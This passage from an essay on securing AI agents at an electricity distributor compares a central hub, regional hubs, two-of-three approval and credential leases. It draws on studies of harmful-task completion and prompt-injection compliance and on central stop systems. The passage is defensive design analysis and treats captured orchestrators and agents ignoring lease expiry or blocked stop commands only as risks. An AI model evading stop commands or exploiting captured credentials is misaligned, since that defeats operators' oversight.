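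The figure probably exaggerates the concentration, since 56 of the 76 servers came from one registry that hosts all its servers on its own platform. At least 9 of the other 20 were on Cloudflare. Sohail took the measurements in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents, and couldn't include companies' private servers. The distributor can check its own concentration more reliably by listing the network, cloud provider and login service behind each of its 12 tool servers.

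### Regional hubs

Regional hubs divide the information that copies of a single hub would each hold in full. The distributor's 11 sites could report to three hubs, two with four sites each and one with three. Each hub would have its own keys, administrators and agents. But if those keys open the whole company's data, a thief gains nearly as much from one regional hub as from the old central one. Each hub therefore needs accounts that cover only its region, and it should treat messages from the other two as untrusted reports.

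Splitting a hub doesn't automatically reduce the expected damage. Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a break-in at a single hub and V the damage it would do. Suppose each regional hub has a chance p₃ of a break-in, which does a third of the damage. The expected yearly damage is p₁V for one hub, and for three it is

3 × p₃ × V/3 = p₃V

If each of the three regional hubs is as easy to break into as the central one, the distributor has smaller incidents three times as often and loses the same amount on average. If dividing the security staff among three hubs makes each easier to break into, the distributor loses more.

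Splitting the hub is more worthwhile when damage grows faster than the area affected. A region whose hub has failed can borrow repair crews from its neighbours, but not if all three regions are in trouble. If damage grew with the square of the area, losing one region would cause V/9 of damage, and the expected damage across all three would be p₃V/3. The split would then be worthwhile unless each regional hub were more than three times as likely to be broken into as a single central hub. Faster-than-proportional damage seems likely for an electricity distributor in a storm, but much less likely for a company mainly worried about stolen model access, because the bill grows roughly in proportion to use.

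### Actions that need several hubs' approval

Regional hubs can also check each other. Before a tool server changes a substation setting or releases the list of weak transformers, it could require signatures from two of the three hubs. The tool server has to verify the signatures itself, since an attacker who controlled a hub could skip any check that ran there. If each hub independently had a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that at least two were would be

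3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This again depends on independence, which is harder to achieve for judgements than for machines. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that approvers with different models can still fail together if they read the same corrupted search index or sensor data. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recommends measuring how often approvers settle on the same wrong answer instead of counting how many suppliers they come from. It cites experiments in which polling several models gave no more truthful answers than asking one, because the models shared misconceptions.

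Better models may not solve this. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents influence one another, reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. Like agents that answer the same question, hubs that approve a switching request should each use different evidence. An ordinary program should enforce fixed safety limits on every hub.

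### Agents that outlast the hub

The distributor could also design its agents to continue safely when they lose contact with the hub. Short-lived credentials can serve as leases, which expire after L seconds unless the hub renews them. If the hub renews a lease every r seconds and then goes down, the agent can keep working for between L − r and L seconds.

A longer lease L lets an agent work through a longer outage, but it also lets a misbehaving agent continue until the lease expires if an attacker blocks the stop command. The distributor might set L to an hour for looking up transformers and one minute for approving work orders. Tool servers must check the lease, because a captured agent could ignore its expiry. When a lease runs out, the agent should save its drafts and leave any unfinished change for a person.

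The costs of the four designs differ:

| Design | Speed | Upkeep | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one hub | Several messages between copies per recorded decision, usually much quicker than a model run | Four machines to protect | Every copy has all of it |
| Three regional hubs | Company-wide jobs wait for the slowest region | Three upgrades, and up to 54 service keys instead of 18 | Each hub sees one region and other regions' summaries |
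| Approval by two of three hubs | Risky actions wait for a second hub | Separate signing keys and sources of evidence | The second hub must see the details of the action |
| Agents with leases | No delay until a lease expires | A lease length for each kind of action | Cut-off agents work from old data |

Losing shared knowledge affects some jobs less than others. To find its 20 transformers in the worst condition, the company can ask each of its three regions for its own worst 20. The company's worst 20 must be among those 60, as long as all three regions use the same scale. A relay model that has failed once in each region is harder to notice, because each hub has a record of only one failure.

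### The case for one hub

People who prefer one hub extend the argument for a single gateway. Besides checking logins and keeping logs in one place, the company has only one system to patch and one place to stop agents. If each of three regional teams installs an urgent fix on time in 90% of cases, all three manage it only 73% of the time. (Staggered upgrades do have one advantage. If the first region installs a malicious release, the other two may find out before they install it.)

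Sohail's survey also shows how central control can strengthen logins. On the hosting platform, which puts one login system in front of every tool server, 53 of 56 servers required a login and none let anyone list its tools without one. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login and 7 let anyone list their tools. Sohail acknowledges that careful operators may have preferred the platform, but a default that applies to everyone also protects operators who never think about logins.

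Seeing all the traffic in one place helps to detect attacks. *Centralized and Distributed Intrusion Detection for Resource Constrained Wireless SDN Networks* (2021) describes how a network controller can analyse traffic from the whole network and reconfigure the network to contain an attack, although an attacker who takes over the controller gains control of the whole network. At the distributor, a thief could use stolen keys sparingly in each region without triggering any regional alarm, but a central log would show the total use.

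The strongest recent example of central stopping is the system that OpenAI's *Control Room* described in November 2026. It tracks every job running models for the company's research and can halt model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Finding and stopping each job separately would probably take an engineer far longer. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, and the attacker's agent on Amazon's decoy tool server tried its first fake credentials within ten seconds.

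Control Room also stops model output if the system itself goes down. This makes sense in a research laboratory, where losing an hour of experiments usually does less harm than running for an hour without supervision. On a storm night, the same rule would let an attacker halt the distributor's agents by disabling one system. The distributor could apply the rule only to agents that can make changes, and let read-only agents continue under their leases.

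The distributor could split its keys and data between regions and still keep one small, separate program to cancel jobs in all of them during a flood. That program doesn't need access to site reports or model providers' keys. An attacker who took it over could cause an outage but couldn't use it to read the reports or approve a work order.

### Experiments that compare designs

Early results favoured central coordination. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) added faulty agents to teams. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in teams with a higher-level agent, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in teams that passed work along a line. The paper attributes the difference to the higher-level agent, which saw several versions of an answer and could reject a bad one. However, the experiments used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. An attacker who took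 over the higher-level agent would also remove its advantage.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under central coordination. The independent agents never communicated, so these figures are weak evidence against regional hubs that check each other. Error growth also didn't significantly predict system performance in the study's statistical model. The study does show that coordination adds a lot of overhead, since hybrid teams, which combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents, needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

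A later paper, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o agents on four sets of harmful tasks. The fairest comparison is between two teams built with the same toolkit, LangGraph, one with a central orchestrator and one without.

| Harmful tasks completed | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
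| Running dangerous code | 62.5% | 52.8% | 24.5% |
| Following injected instructions | 81.5% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Misusing websites | 46.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Misusing other tools | 57.3% | 19.0% | 27.6% |

The decentralised team was much safer on code tasks and somewhat worse or about equal on others. The choice of toolkit mattered at least as much. A central team built with Magentic completed 83.7% of the dangerous code tasks. Its orchestrator assigned one small step at a time, such as clicking a button, so the agents below it had little chance of recognising a harmful plan. At the distributor, an agent told only to "send this file" can't judge whether the file should leave the company.

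Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, kept the agents' roles the same and changed only who could communicate with whom. In browser tasks, GPT-4o teams completed 31% of harmful requests with a central orchestrator and 7% as peers. In coding tasks, teams with a central orchestrator completed the fewest harmful requests, at 17.5%, compared with 20.6% for peers and 42.5% for a chain of agents. The central design was also the safest of the three on desktop tasks.

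The peers completed only 81% of ordinary browser tasks, while the central team completed 97.6%. Giving the peers a shared memory closed this gap and only slightly raised the share of harmful tasks they completed, to 8%. The design mattered less with newer models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests, however the roles were arranged.

Some of the best evidence for splitting the hub comes from a simulated game. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), four defenders protected an area against two or four intruders, and a language model controlled each player. In one team, a commander assigned every task. In another, the defenders bid for tasks and an ordinary auction program settled conflicts. In a third, each defender took the task it had bid highest on.

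Intruders got through in 32% of games against the commander, 29% against the independent defenders and 15% against the auction team. Most of the improvement seems to come from the auction, because the independent defenders were just as decentralised and did little better than the commander. The result also fits Berdoz and colleagues' earlier finding that agents struggle to reach agreement by discussion.

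Communication failures hurt the commander-led team most. Its breach rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages were lost in bursts, 12 when one defender sent false reports and 18 when radio range was short. The auction team's rate changed by at most 5 points. But a stronger model in the commander's role cut breaches by 30 points under false reports, so using a better orchestrator may help as much as reorganising the team. The defenders were also points moving in a flat arena for 40 seconds, a much simpler task than running a storm inspection.

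These experiments barely test the main argument for several hubs. Arora, Hagag and their colleagues studied users who asked for harmful things, and Ullah and colleagues studied lost messages and false reports. None of them measured what an attacker could do with a captured orchestrator's credentials in each design, although splitting the hub should help most against that kind of attack.

### Measurements that would settle it

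The most useful experiment would give attackers control of one part of each design, including the orchestrator, and record which keys, data and actions they could reach within a day. Both designs should have the same jobs, models and security budget. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from extra security staff, for example, rather than the number of hubs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, similarly focuses on what information and authority an attacker can still reach, and examines whether tests confirm the effect on the whole system.

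Operators could estimate β from their own records by measuring how much downtime affected every copy at once. They could do the same for break-ins. If intruders in one regional hub usually reach the other two within days, the distributor would do better to keep one hub and spend the money on narrower permissions.

If two hubs must both approve a request, they need to be tested together, because they may make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves 2% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, 0.04% will get past both. If tests show that 1% get past both, the second hub has only halved the risk, and a different source of evidence would probably help more than a third hub.

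The distributor should also time the installation of an urgent fix everywhere and the shutdown of every agent, once on a normal day and once with part of the network disconnected. A single hub should be much faster on the normal day. If regional hubs were nearly as fast that day and still worked during the disconnection, the main practical argument for one hub would be much weaker.
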